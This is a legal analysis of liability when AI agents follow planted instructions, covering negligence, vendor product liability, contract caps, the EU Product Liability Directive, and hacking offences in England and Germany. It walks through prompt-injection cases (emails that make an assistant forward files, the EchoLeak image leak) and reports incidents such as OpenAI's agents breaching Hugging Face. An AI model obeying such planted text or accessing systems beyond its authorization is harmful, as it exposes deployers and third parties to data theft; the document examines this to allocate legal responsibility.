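The approval step is justified only if a successful attack would cost more than about $556,000. A deployer can bring the loss below that figure by restricting the agent to less sensitive files. Suppose the restriction costs $20,000 a year and reduces the cost of a successful attack from $2 million to $300,000. The expected loss would fall by $340,000. The deployer could then reasonably leave out the approval step, and a claimant who complained that there was no human check would be relying on the wrong precaution.

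The calculation also depends on how well the model resists attacks. If only 1% of attacks succeeded without the approval step, and the step again stopped nine out of ten of those, it would save $72,000 a year at the higher loss figure, which would no longer justify its $100,000 cost. Omitting a human check could therefore be reasonable with a more robust model, even if it would be careless with a weaker one.

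In Hand's formula, *L* includes other people's losses in full. If $1.8 million of a $2 million loss would fall on customers and only $200,000 on the deployer, the approval step would save the deployer just $36,000 a year, so it would be tempted to skip the step. Skipping it would still be careless under the formula, because *L* is the whole $2 million.

In any real calculation, the least reliable number is likely to be the share of messages that carry planted instructions. Published tests measure how often an attack works once an agent reads it, not how common such messages are. But a deployer does not need a precise estimate if the potential loss is large enough. In the example, the approval step would pay for itself at the higher loss figure even if only one message in 180,000 were malicious.

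### When the attacker's crime relieves the deployer

A careless deployer can still argue that the attacker caused the harm. Courts call a later act that might relieve an earlier careless party of liability an intervening cause, and a superseding cause if they decide that it does. A deliberate crime used to be likely to count as superseding. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railway had spilled gasoline from a derailed tank car, and a man struck a match, causing an explosion. The court thought the railway should pay if he had only wanted to light a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

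Modern courts ask whether the crime was one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), the federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord responsible for an intruder's attack on a tenant. The landlord had let the building's security decline while crime in its hallways increased. Someone who carelessly leaves off a lock can hardly avoid responsibility by blaming the criminal who came in, because the lock was meant to keep criminals out.

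Planted instructions fit this rule closely. The only reason to keep strangers' text away from an agent's powerful tools is that a stranger may try to misuse the tools, so the stranger's crime in Case A or Case C is the very risk that the precaution is meant to guard against. The situation is different if a dishonest administrator at the deployer copies the same files directly from the server, because any carelessness by the deployer about its agent had nothing to do with that theft.

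The claimant must also show that the missing precaution would have made a difference. If the employee in Case A approved every request without reading it, an extra approval screen might not have saved the files. The deployer's logs can be evidence on this point, and a jury may be unwilling to give the benefit of the doubt to a deployer that kept none.

The attacker is also liable, but may never be found. States differ on whether a jury may assign most of the blame to an absent criminal and so reduce what the careless defendant pays. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, recommends against this reduction when the defendant's fault was failing to protect the claimant from that crime. Otherwise, a deployer that made an attack easy would pay less when the attack was worse.

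### Treating the agent like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, a claimant would not need to argue about the cost of approval steps. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses the law and economics of agency to analyse AI agents, and cites earlier scholarship on the comparison with employers. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as monitoring them and penalising misconduct, will work as well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions that are hard to interpret. That is a reason to hold the organisation liable, since threatening the agent with penalties achieves nothing.

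The comparison with an employee is imperfect because vicarious liability normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong herself, and software cannot be careless in the legal sense. A court could instead ask whether a reasonable employee would have done what the agent did. A reasonable secretary would not send the company's files to a stranger because an email told her to, so the deployer in Case A would probably be liable under that test. But a convincing forgery of her manager's orders might well fool her, in which case neither she nor her employer would be liable on this basis.

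The employee must also have been acting in the course of her work. A secretary whom a fraudster deceives is still doing her job, however badly. But if a claimant tries to prove that the attacker accessed the computer by arguing that the hijacked agent was acting for the attacker, the deployer will use the same argument to show that the agent had stopped working for the deployer.

A court that follows the Ninth Circuit in calling an agent a tool will probably not apply vicarious liability to it, because people are liable for using a tool carelessly, not vicariously liable for the tool itself. The doctrine may still apply to the people who use or manage the agent. If the analyst in Case C carelessly gave the agent access to every saved password in her browser, or an administrator carelessly ignored a warning about its behaviour, the firm is vicariously liable for that carelessness in the ordinary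 way, and the court does not need to compare the agent to an employee.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The firm in Case C counts as a user, so it could not escape liability in California merely because nobody at the firm told the agent to log in.

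In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was, in effect, responsible for its own actions.

Under AB 316, the firm could not defend itself merely by saying that the agent made its own decision. The statute does not create a duty of care, lift the economic loss rule or make anyone liable without fault. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. The firm could therefore blame the attacker who hijacked its agent and argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the hijacking. In practice, the statute should refocus the argument on what the deployer allowed the agent to do.

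### The Binance theft

The largest recent theft involving a company's own AI tool shows that the way attackers got hold of the tool matters a great deal. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and, after several interviews, got him to download a coding test containing malware.

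On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes and then moved on to others.

That account does not involve planted instructions. The attackers seem to have used the AI tool from a computer they already controlled. Binance has not explained exactly what the tool did for them. A security expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* said that the company's own AI tools had become part of the hack, and that the hack had exposed the risks of poor security around AI at work.

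A customer who sued Binance for negligence would find duty the easiest element to prove, because Binance held the customer's assets, although their contract might limit the claim. Loss would be harder to prove, since Binance has promised to cover all customer losses. To show breach, the customer would point to the June warning and ask why a tool available on one engineer's computer could help anyone take over two other people's systems. A claim that Binance had carelessly exposed the tool to text from strangers would fail, because that carelessness, if it existed, did not lead to this theft.

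Binance would probably say that the attackers had already compromised an engineer's computer and might have reached the wallet developers without the AI tool. If that is true, the tool's wide powers did not cause the loss. Blaming the thieves would be a weaker defence, since an exchange that guards billions of dollars has to expect theft. If the coding test had contained planted instructions instead of malware, much the same precaution would have been relevant, namely a limit on what the tool could do to other people's systems, whoever was giving it orders.

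## Liability of the vendor that built the agent

A deployer whose agent followed a stranger's instructions may want the vendor to pay for the damage, but it can't use the CFAA for this. The last sentence of § 1030(g), in the official text on GovInfo, rules out suits "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware".

Congress added that sentence in 2001. Two years earlier, in *Shaw v. Toshiba*, a federal court in Texas had let laptop owners sue under the CFAA over faulty code in their floppy-disk controllers, reasoning that shipping the code could be a harmful transmission. Toshiba settled for about $2.1 billion.

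The CFAA's bar on negligent-design claims prevents a victim from arguing under that statute that the vendor should have trained its model better or put a stronger filter in front of it. The bar would not protect a vendor that deliberately built in a secret way to copy its customers' files, since that isn't negligence. It also does not affect state law claims, so victims can still sue for negligence, defective products or breach of contract. Victims lose little because of the bar, since a merely careless vendor would seldom have the intent that § 1030 requires.

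### Whether an agent is a product

A victim can sue a vendor for negligence, and must prove the same elements as in a suit against a deployer. Product liability may be easier to prove, because the seller of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. But product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, so the economic loss rule will exclude many claims over copied files.

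The claimant must also persuade the court that the agent is a product. The American Law Institute defines products as tangible goods and other things that people sell and use in a similar enough way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

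Courts have since moved some way towards treating software as a product. In 2023, in federal litigation over social media addiction, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers examined the apps feature by feature instead of deciding whether a whole app was a product. Judge Anne Conway applied similar reasoning to AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with a chatbot. Conway let the product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in its conversations. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling.

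Both judges decided only that claims could go ahead, and many more claims are pending. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a suit over another suicide. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn.

Conway's distinction between how software works and the ideas it expresses fits planted instructions better than it fits the chatbot cases. A company that loses its files objects that the agent sent them away, which concerns how the software works, rather than to any idea the agent expressed. The vendor's better argument is that an agent running on its own servers is a service, though the law would then treat a downloaded coding tool and a hosted one differently for the same fault.

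### Defects when no design is immune

Under product law, a product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. A manufacturing defect occurs when a product departs from the maker's own plan, as a cracked bottle does. Such defects will rarely matter for agents, since customers normally get the same software, but a server that went live without its usual filter might qualify.

Most disputes will be about the agent's design. Many states require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the vendor could practicably have sold. The alternative only has to reduce the risk, so the claimant can meet this requirement even though no known model always ignores planted text. Similarly, a jury can find that a carmaker put the fuel tank in a dangerous place even though no car protects its passengers in every crash.

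A safer alternative design can use the same model. A version of Copilot that never fetched outside images automatically would have prevented the leak in EchoLeak, even if the model still followed the instructions in the email. If there had been a real victim, Microsoft's later fix could have been used as evidence against it. Federal courts don't admit a later repair to prove a defect, but they may admit it to show that a safer design was feasible if the vendor disputes this.

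California gives claimants two other ways to prove a design defect under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the harm, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The first test fits a coding agent poorly because ordinary consumers have no settled expectations about one. The second would make the vendor justify its design choices with its own test results.

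Vendors often leave safety features for the customer to switch on. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm, and one of its buses backed into an employee. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable if the buyer knew the product well, knew about the option and was better placed to judge whether it was needed. A vendor whose agent offers an approval step could make the same argument about a software company that turned it off in Case B. The argument is weaker if the customer is a small business that has never heard of planted instructions, or if the vendor made the setting hard to find.

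A warning helps only people who can act on it. OpenAI's advice to keep an agent logged out of websites it doesn't need is useful to a deployer, but a general statement that an agent makes mistakes is much less useful. Neither warning reaches the third company in Case C. Courts also tend not to accept a warning in place of a safer design that the vendor could reasonably have adopted.

### The attacker's text as misuse or tampering

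The vendor may argue that its agent was sound until a criminal interfered with it. Manufacturers must allow for misuse they can foresee, but are usually not liable if someone substantially alters the product after the sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer.

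A closer comparison is *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988). A woman died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. A federal court in New York rejected the claims against the maker, whose packaging was not tamper-proof but had several tamper-resistant features. A vendor with good filters would want a court to treat planted text the same way.

It is better to treat planted text as misuse that vendors, like deployers, can foresee than as an alteration of the agent. The poisoned capsule in *Elsroth* no longer contained what the maker had put in it, whereas an agent that reads a planted email is unchanged, and the vendor sold it to read text from strangers. *Elsroth* is still useful on design, because a court may find a vendor's precautions good enough even though a criminal got past them.

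Robinson, the case about the hole in the gate, is a better precedent when the deployer has changed the agent, for example by removing a filter or adding a tool that lets it run commands as an administrator. An attacker who replaces one of the agent's tools has also altered the product. If the attacker only gets text into the agent's memory, it is less clear whether the product has been altered, since the vendor designed the memory to store what the agent reads.

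### How contracts move the loss

A deployer usually accepts the vendor's terms before using the agent, and those terms may decide a dispute before anyone discusses whether the agent was defective. A disclaimer removes promises about quality that the law would otherwise imply. A liability cap limits what the vendor pays, often to a year's fees. An indemnity requires one party to reimburse the other for claims by outsiders.

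Anthropic's terms of service forbid using the agent's actions to gain unauthorized access to any system. In its API terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic warns that actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended", and in its terms for schools it disclaims responsibility for third-party features. A vendor could cite the ban on unauthorized access against a firm whose agent broke into a computer, even though the firm never chose to use the agent that way.

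Suppose a deployer pays $60,000 a year for its agent, the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, and the theft of files in Case A costs the deployer $2 million. Even if the deployer proves that the agent was defective, it recovers at most $60,000 unless a court refuses to enforce the cap. Courts sometimes refuse if the vendor was grossly negligent or the customer was a consumer with no real choice about the terms.

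The third company in Case C never agreed to the terms between the vendor and the firm, so an indemnity in those terms cannot take away its claim. American courts stopped requiring a contract between the victim and the manufacturer after *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), and California extended strict product liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). If the third company has a valid claim for $2 million, it can pursue the vendor for the full amount. The vendor may then use the indemnity to recover the money from the firm, but if the firm has only $500,000, the vendor bears the other $1.5 million.

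### Model developers, agent builders and tool suppliers

The "vendor" may be several companies, each in control of different precautions.

| Company | What it controls | A defect that a claimant might allege |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, resistance to planted text, filters on its own servers | The model obeys crude hidden text that the developer's own tests had caught |
| Agent builder | Which text reaches the model, which tools it can use, when a person must approve, how answers appear | The program fetches outside images automatically, as in EchoLeak |
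| Tool supplier | What a tool does with a request, how narrowly a customer can set its permissions | A mail connector offers access to the whole mailbox or none |

Under product liability law, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made the product defective. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let claims against Google continue based on the allegation that Google had helped integrate its models into the chatbot app.

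A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model will say that it did not choose the tools. That defence is strong if a builder ignored the developer's guidance and gave the model an administrator's password, but weak if the developer advertised the model as safe for reading email and running commands unattended. At Cline, Anthropic supplied the model, but Cline chose to let anyone start the process and to let that process share storage with the publishing job. Those two choices look like the more obvious targets for a claim, even if it turns out that the intruder got in through a bug report.

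### The September 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), alleges that about 700 agents took part. It accuses OpenAI of violating California's Penal Code § 502 by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing access to them, taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant".

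Under § 502, the natural claimant is the owner of the computers, but Hugging Face had not sued. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant challenge an unlawful business practice that caused it to lose money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in a 2023 case against the health insurer Aetna. OpenAI could reply that explaining AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work.

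LASST wants an injunction that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, either directly or through its agents. It is not asking for damages, which that law doesn't offer private claimants. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports the allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". This allegation looks like the hardest part to prove, since OpenAI's account doesn't describe anyone who knew of the attack while it was happening. LASST also cites AB 316, but that statute doesn't establish what OpenAI's staff knew.

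OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". There appears to have been no ruling as of early December 2026. Two more suits under the Unfair Competition Law were filed in November, one by California and one by a group of nonprofits against five AI companies. The nonprofits' complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), says that companies were investigating thousands of incidents in which their models acted without human intervention.

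A suit over planted instructions would differ from LASST's challenge to OpenAI. OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face and was running them itself, whereas the vendor in Case C has sold a finished agent to another firm and may know nothing about the task. LASST is challenging how OpenAI tests models it has not yet sold, but the third company would want money, so it would probably claim negligence or a defective product. The vendor could also blame a human attacker. Without a detailed public report like OpenAI's to start from, the third company would have to get the records from the firm and the vendor, each of which would have reason to blame the other.

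### What Anthropic told investors

The day after LASST sued, Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that customers and users might bring claims over rogue agents and that the legal framework is uncertain. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the company doubts whether its liability caps would be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims. Anthropic also considers it unclear whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else, and when they legally bind the organisation that deployed the agent.

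Anthropic's IPO filing became public on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company expects possible claims for product liability, negligence, breaches of consumer law and failure to warn.

Companies list every serious risk in a prospectus, partly so that investors cannot later complain that they weren't warned, so these warnings are not an admission that Anthropic would lose. The statement about caps is still notable, because a vendor normally has good reason to insist that its contracts are enforceable.

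In September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should answer for an unforeseen result. The person who plants instructions is neither the developer nor the user, so Ferguson's comments don't settle who pays when that person has disappeared.

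### The European Product Liability Directive

European law will soon make it easier to prove a case against a vendor, but it does not cover most of the losses in the three cases. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether people download it or use it online. Its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but an open-source tool like Cline's might still be covered if a court considered its supply commercial.

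An agent already on the market stays under the old rules unless its vendor substantially modifies it. Vendors update their agents constantly, so courts may have to decide which updates count as substantial modifications.

A product is defective under the EU Product Liability Directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* lists safety-related cybersecurity requirements and the effect of other connected products among the factors to consider. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. But Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can still be liable for a missing security update while it controls the software. This matters for agents because attackers keep finding wording that older filters don't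 catch.

Manufacturers can also plead that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence will not help much with planted instructions, which vendors have known about for years. To help claimants with evidence, a court can order a vendor to disclose relevant records and presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses.

The rule on third parties especially favours victims. A court may not reduce the manufacturer's liability merely because someone else's act contributed to the damage, and the preamble mentions attackers who exploit a cybersecurity weakness. A vendor therefore cannot pay less by blaming an unknown criminal, though it might be able to in some US states. It also cannot limit this liability by contract.

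However, only individuals can claim under the directive. It compensates them for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. It abolishes the old €500 deduction for property damage. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. Its preamble distinguishes leaked data from corrupted data, but people whose details leak may have a separate claim under data protection law.

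Under the directive, someone whose home assistant deletes the family photographs because of a planted email may be able to claim the cost of restoring them. The company in Case A has no claim, and neither do customers whose messages the attacker only copied. In Case B, a private customer might recover losses if the infected software destroyed personal files, but the software company could not recover its own. The third company in Case C has no claim even if the agent wipes its entire database.

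Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The German Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition announced that week that the act had passed. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December and let consumers claim for lost data.

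Austria is late in implementing the directive. Its draft law was open for comment until 12 November, and Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December. A directive binds governments, not private companies, so an Austrian who loses her photographs in the meantime will have to sue the vendor under existing Austrian law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may have a claim against the state for the delay.

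## Computer misuse offences in England, Germany and international treaties

In the United States, much of the argument about planted instructions is over who accessed the computer. That question mostly doesn't arise in English law, because the main English hacking offence is worded differently. The German offence requires the attacker to have overcome the security that protected the data, and someone who merely prompts an agent to open a file may not have done so.

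### Causing a computer to perform a function

Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to a person who "causes a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure unauthorized access to a program or data in any computer. The person must know that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

These words fit an attacker who never connects to the victim's computer much better than the American "accesses", which the US Supreme Court takes to mean entering. The English prosecutor only has to show that the attacker made some computer do something, and sending an email or uploading a web page is enough because his own machine performs a function. His intent need not be directed at any particular computer or data, so it doesn't matter that he left the text for whichever agent came along.

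Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person secures access to data if, by causing a computer to perform a function, they alter, erase, copy, move or use the data, or have it "output from the computer in which it is held". In England, making the assistant in EchoLeak send the data to the attacker would therefore itself be access, which removes the difficulty of finding a separate entry by the attacker.

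The defendant also need not reach any data to commit the offence, as Ormerod and Laird (2021) explain in *Computer misuse offences*, a chapter of their criminal law textbook. Switching on a computer can be enough, although his intent would then be hard to prove. An attacker has therefore committed the full offence even if a filter blocks his email, whereas an American prosecutor would have to charge an attempt. If he sought access to commit a serious crime such as blackmail, section 2 raises the maximum sentence to five years.

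Valid credentials are a weak defence under the English Act. A person's access is unauthorized if they are not entitled to control access and lack consent "to access by him" from someone who is. The deployer has consented to its employee's access through the assistant, but not to access by the stranger who emailed her.

*Ellis v DPP* (2001) supports this reading. Ellis used computers that other people had left logged in and argued that this was like reading a discarded newspaper, but the court disagreed. An agent working in an employee's session is in some ways like a computer left logged in, except that the attacker operates it through written instructions.

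Deploying an agent carelessly is not a crime under English law. Recklessness is not enough under section 1. In Case C, the analyst causes a computer to perform a function when she asks for the price comparison, but she intends to see public prices and doesn't know about the login. Ormerod and Laird think wilful blindness should count as knowledge, but merely thinking that one might be exceeding one's authority should not. A manager who learns of the break-in and tells the agent to continue has both the intent and the knowledge that section 1 requires.

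### DPP v Lennon and the open mailbox

An attacker might argue that a company with a public email address has consented to receive his message. The High Court considered the limits of such consent in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon was 16 when the insurer Domestic & General dismissed him after three months' work. He used a program called Avalanche to bombard the company with emails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. He set it to keep sending until someone stopped it. The judgment puts the number of emails at about five million in one place and half a million in another.

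Prosecutors charged Lennon under an earlier version of section 3, which covered unauthorized modification of a computer's contents. Each email added data to the company's servers. A district judge threw out the charge because the servers existed to receive email, and the prosecution appealed.

Mr Justice Jack agreed that the owner of a computer that can receive email normally consents to receiving it, much as a householder lets visitors walk up the path. But just as the householder does not consent to a burglar on the path or a letter box choked with rubbish, the owner does not consent to messages sent "for the purpose of interrupting the proper operation and use of his system". He suggested asking what the company would have said if Lennon had requested permission first. The case went back to the lower court, where Lennon pleaded guilty, according to Pinsent Masons' *Denial of service attacker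 sentenced to curfew*.

The same test works well for an email written to hijack an AI assistant. No company would agree if a stranger asked to send it a message that made its software forward him confidential files. The attacker would have expected that refusal, which helps to prove he knew he had no consent. By contrast, the Sixth Circuit in *Pulte* rejected an access claim over a flood of emails because anyone could write to the company.

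The analogy has limits, however. Lord Justice Keene agreed with the result in *Lennon* on narrower grounds. He distinguished unwanted emails that do no harm to a server from bulk emails that overwhelm it, and thought an owner who hadn't blocked the harmless ones might have consented to them. A single planted paragraph does not overwhelm a server. It may also be part of a genuine business letter, in which case the sender is communicating with the employee as well as trying to misuse her AI assistant.

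*Lennon* was also about consent to receiving messages, whereas the main complaint in Case A is about what happened to the files afterwards. Even if the company consented to receiving the email, it did not consent to the sender accessing its files. A prosecutor would therefore do better to rely on section 17 for the access and use *Lennon* only if the attacker claims that an open inbox is an invitation. If the text is on a web page, consent to email is not an issue because the attacker has sent the company nothing.

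### Impairment by intent or recklessness

Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* now covers any unauthorized act in relation to a computer by someone who knows that it is unauthorized. The person must also intend to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or to hinder access to a program or data, or be reckless about doing so. No impairment has to occur. The section expressly includes "causing an act to be done", which fits an attacker who works through an agent. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

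In Case B, the attacker is more exposed under section 3, where recklessness is enough, than under the American transmission offence, which requires intent to cause damage. If he wants only to copy source code but realises that his program may corrupt the build server, and unreasonably takes that risk, he commits the section 3 offence. The offence still does not cover a deployer who is merely careless, because the prosecutor must prove that the deployer knew the act was unauthorised.

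Section 3 is less useful in Case A because copying files from a mailbox usually impairs nothing. In *Zezev* (2002), the court held that an email with a false sender impaired the reliability of a computer's data, so a planted email that falsely names the IT department as its sender might do the same. Ormerod and Laird object that such an email is false about its own origin but makes nothing else on the computer less reliable, and their objection seems right.

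Section 3ZA covers the worst attacks, those in which unauthorized acts cause or risk serious damage to, for example, human welfare or the economy. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reports the second conviction under it. In July 2026 two young men each received five and a half years in prison for an attack on London's transport authority that cost it about £39 million in damage and lost income. Planted instructions that made an agent shut down a hospital's computers could lead to the same charge.

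Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person can also commit fraud by making a false representation to a device that responds without human involvement. The person must intend a gain or loss of money or other property, and English courts do not treat confidential information as property. Someone who takes files to sell them is therefore easier to convict of fraud than someone who only wants to read them.

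### Reform of the English Act

The government's planned reforms do not appear to have become law as of early December 2026. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who find and report security flaws (Computing, *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*, 2025). In May 2026 the government announced a National Security Bill, which would also give law enforcement updated powers (DLA Piper, 2026).

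The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the proposed defence, that it would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. They would also need British nationality and an accreditation that only about 300 people hold. As described, the defence would not protect a researcher who sent planted instructions to a company's AI assistant to test whether it would follow them.

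The proposals would also require researchers to carry out tests personally, but it is unclear whether a test run by an AI agent would qualify. Poireault reports separate plans for court orders, expected in late 2027 or early 2028, that would restrict people whom the police consider a continuing cyber threat. None of these plans would make it harder to convict an attacker in the three cases.

### Germany and the overcoming of security

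Section 202a of the German Criminal Code punishes a person who, without authorization, obtains access to data for himself or someone else by overcoming its security. The data must not be intended for him and must be specially secured against unauthorized access. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. *Die Strafbarkeit des „Hackings“* (2024), a comparison of hacking laws by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages), examines each requirement separately.

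In Case A, most elements of the German offence are easy to prove. The files are not intended for the attacker, the company's login protects them, and he obtains access when they reach him. Because the offence depends on who obtained access to the data, there is less need to decide who entered the system. It is harder to prove that he overcame the login, because the assistant was already inside with the company's permission and he got it to send the files out.

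A defence lawyer would compare the person who planted the instructions to a fraudster who persuades a secretary to email him a document. The fraudster deceives her but does not overcome her computer's password, because she was entitled to open the document and sent it herself. The German constitution also forbids courts to extend a criminal offence by analogy to the defendant's disadvantage, so a judge cannot convict merely because the conduct resembles hacking.

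The prosecutor would reply that the secretary made a decision and the assistant did not, and that the attacker got round a login meant to keep strangers out. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an IT administrator who copied emails from password-protected mailboxes at the health ministry had overcome their protection, even though his technical rights made this easy. Like the attacker in Case A, he got round a login without cracking a password. But he deliberately misused powers he held himself, whereas the attacker has none and has to get an agent to use its powers.

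A filter against planted text would considerably strengthen the prosecution's case. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter, and a German court could treat such a filter as part of the mailbox's security. The model's training to ignore strangers is a less convincing barrier, because it works only some of the time and was not designed to protect any particular data. An attacker who defeats a filter therefore probably commits the offence. If the assistant has no filter and the attacker just asks it for the files, it is doubtful that this is an offence. This difference is odd, because the mailbox requires a password in both cases.

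German lawyers have written about prompt injection, though not always about this point. *When AI Is Hijacked* (2026), by the German law firm Heuking, describes an email assistant that forwards internal documents to outsiders, much as in Case A. It covers compliance and civil liability but not § 202a. At a justice ministry symposium in September 2023, participants considered adding a definition of overcoming access security to the Code, according to minutes from the Bundesministerium der Justiz (2024). Most thought § 202a was already broad enough without a separate offence of digital trespass. A reform draft from the Bundesministerium der Justiz (2024) addressed the risk that § 202a deters legitimate security research.

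The other two cases are easier. In Case B, the attacker's program changes data on the build server. Unlawfully altering or deleting data is an offence under § 303a, whether or not the attacker overcame any security. He probably also violates § 202a. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice applied § 202a to a man who hid malicious software in files that people downloaded and opened themselves, and an agent that installs the attacker's program is in a similar position to those people.

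In Case C, the agent uses a password that the third company never issued to the attacker. A court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 in 2024 for entering a database with a password he had found in readable form in a company's software. If using that password counted as overcoming the database's security, using one planted on a web page should too.

An attempt to commit the § 202a offence is not punishable. If the agent refuses to send the files, the attacker may therefore escape punishment in Germany for an email that would be a completed offence in England. Attempts to alter or delete data are punishable under German law.

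### The minimum in the treaties

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that the US, the UK and Germany have all ratified, leaves room for both the English and the German approach. It requires each country to make four kinds of intentional conduct criminal:

- Article 2 covers access to all or part of a computer system without right. A country may limit the offence to people who infringe security measures, as Germany does.
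- Article 3 covers interception of non-public data transmissions by technical means. It fits planted instructions poorly, because the agent sends the data to the attacker and he doesn't have to intercept anything.
- Article 4 covers damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data. A country may limit the offence to serious harm.
- Article 5 covers serious hindering of a computer system by, for example, transmitting or deleting data.

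The convention's explanatory report slightly supports the attacker's case. It describes access as entering a system and excludes the mere sending of an email or file to it. But this exclusion covers only "mere" sending, and in Case A the prosecutor complains that the email made an assistant open and send files.

EU Directive 2013/40 sets a similar minimum for member states, but it requires them to punish illegal access only if the offender infringes a security measure, and it lets them leave out minor cases. A country could therefore comply with the Directive and still have no offence covering an attacker who merely gets an unprotected assistant to follow planted instructions. The Directive no longer binds the UK, and it lets member states pass broader laws like England's.

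### Companies that failed to supervise

Under Article 10 of the Directive, member states must also be able to hold a company liable if someone in a leading position commits one of the offences for its benefit, or if a lack of supervision by such a person allowed someone under the company's authority to do so. The penalty need not be criminal. Germany, for example, fines companies under its law on regulatory offences.

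This would be hard to use against a firm that let its agent run without any checks. The attacker is not under the firm's authority, and the agent is under its authority but is not a person who can commit an offence. The theft also normally benefits the attacker, and in Cases A and B the deployer is itself a victim.

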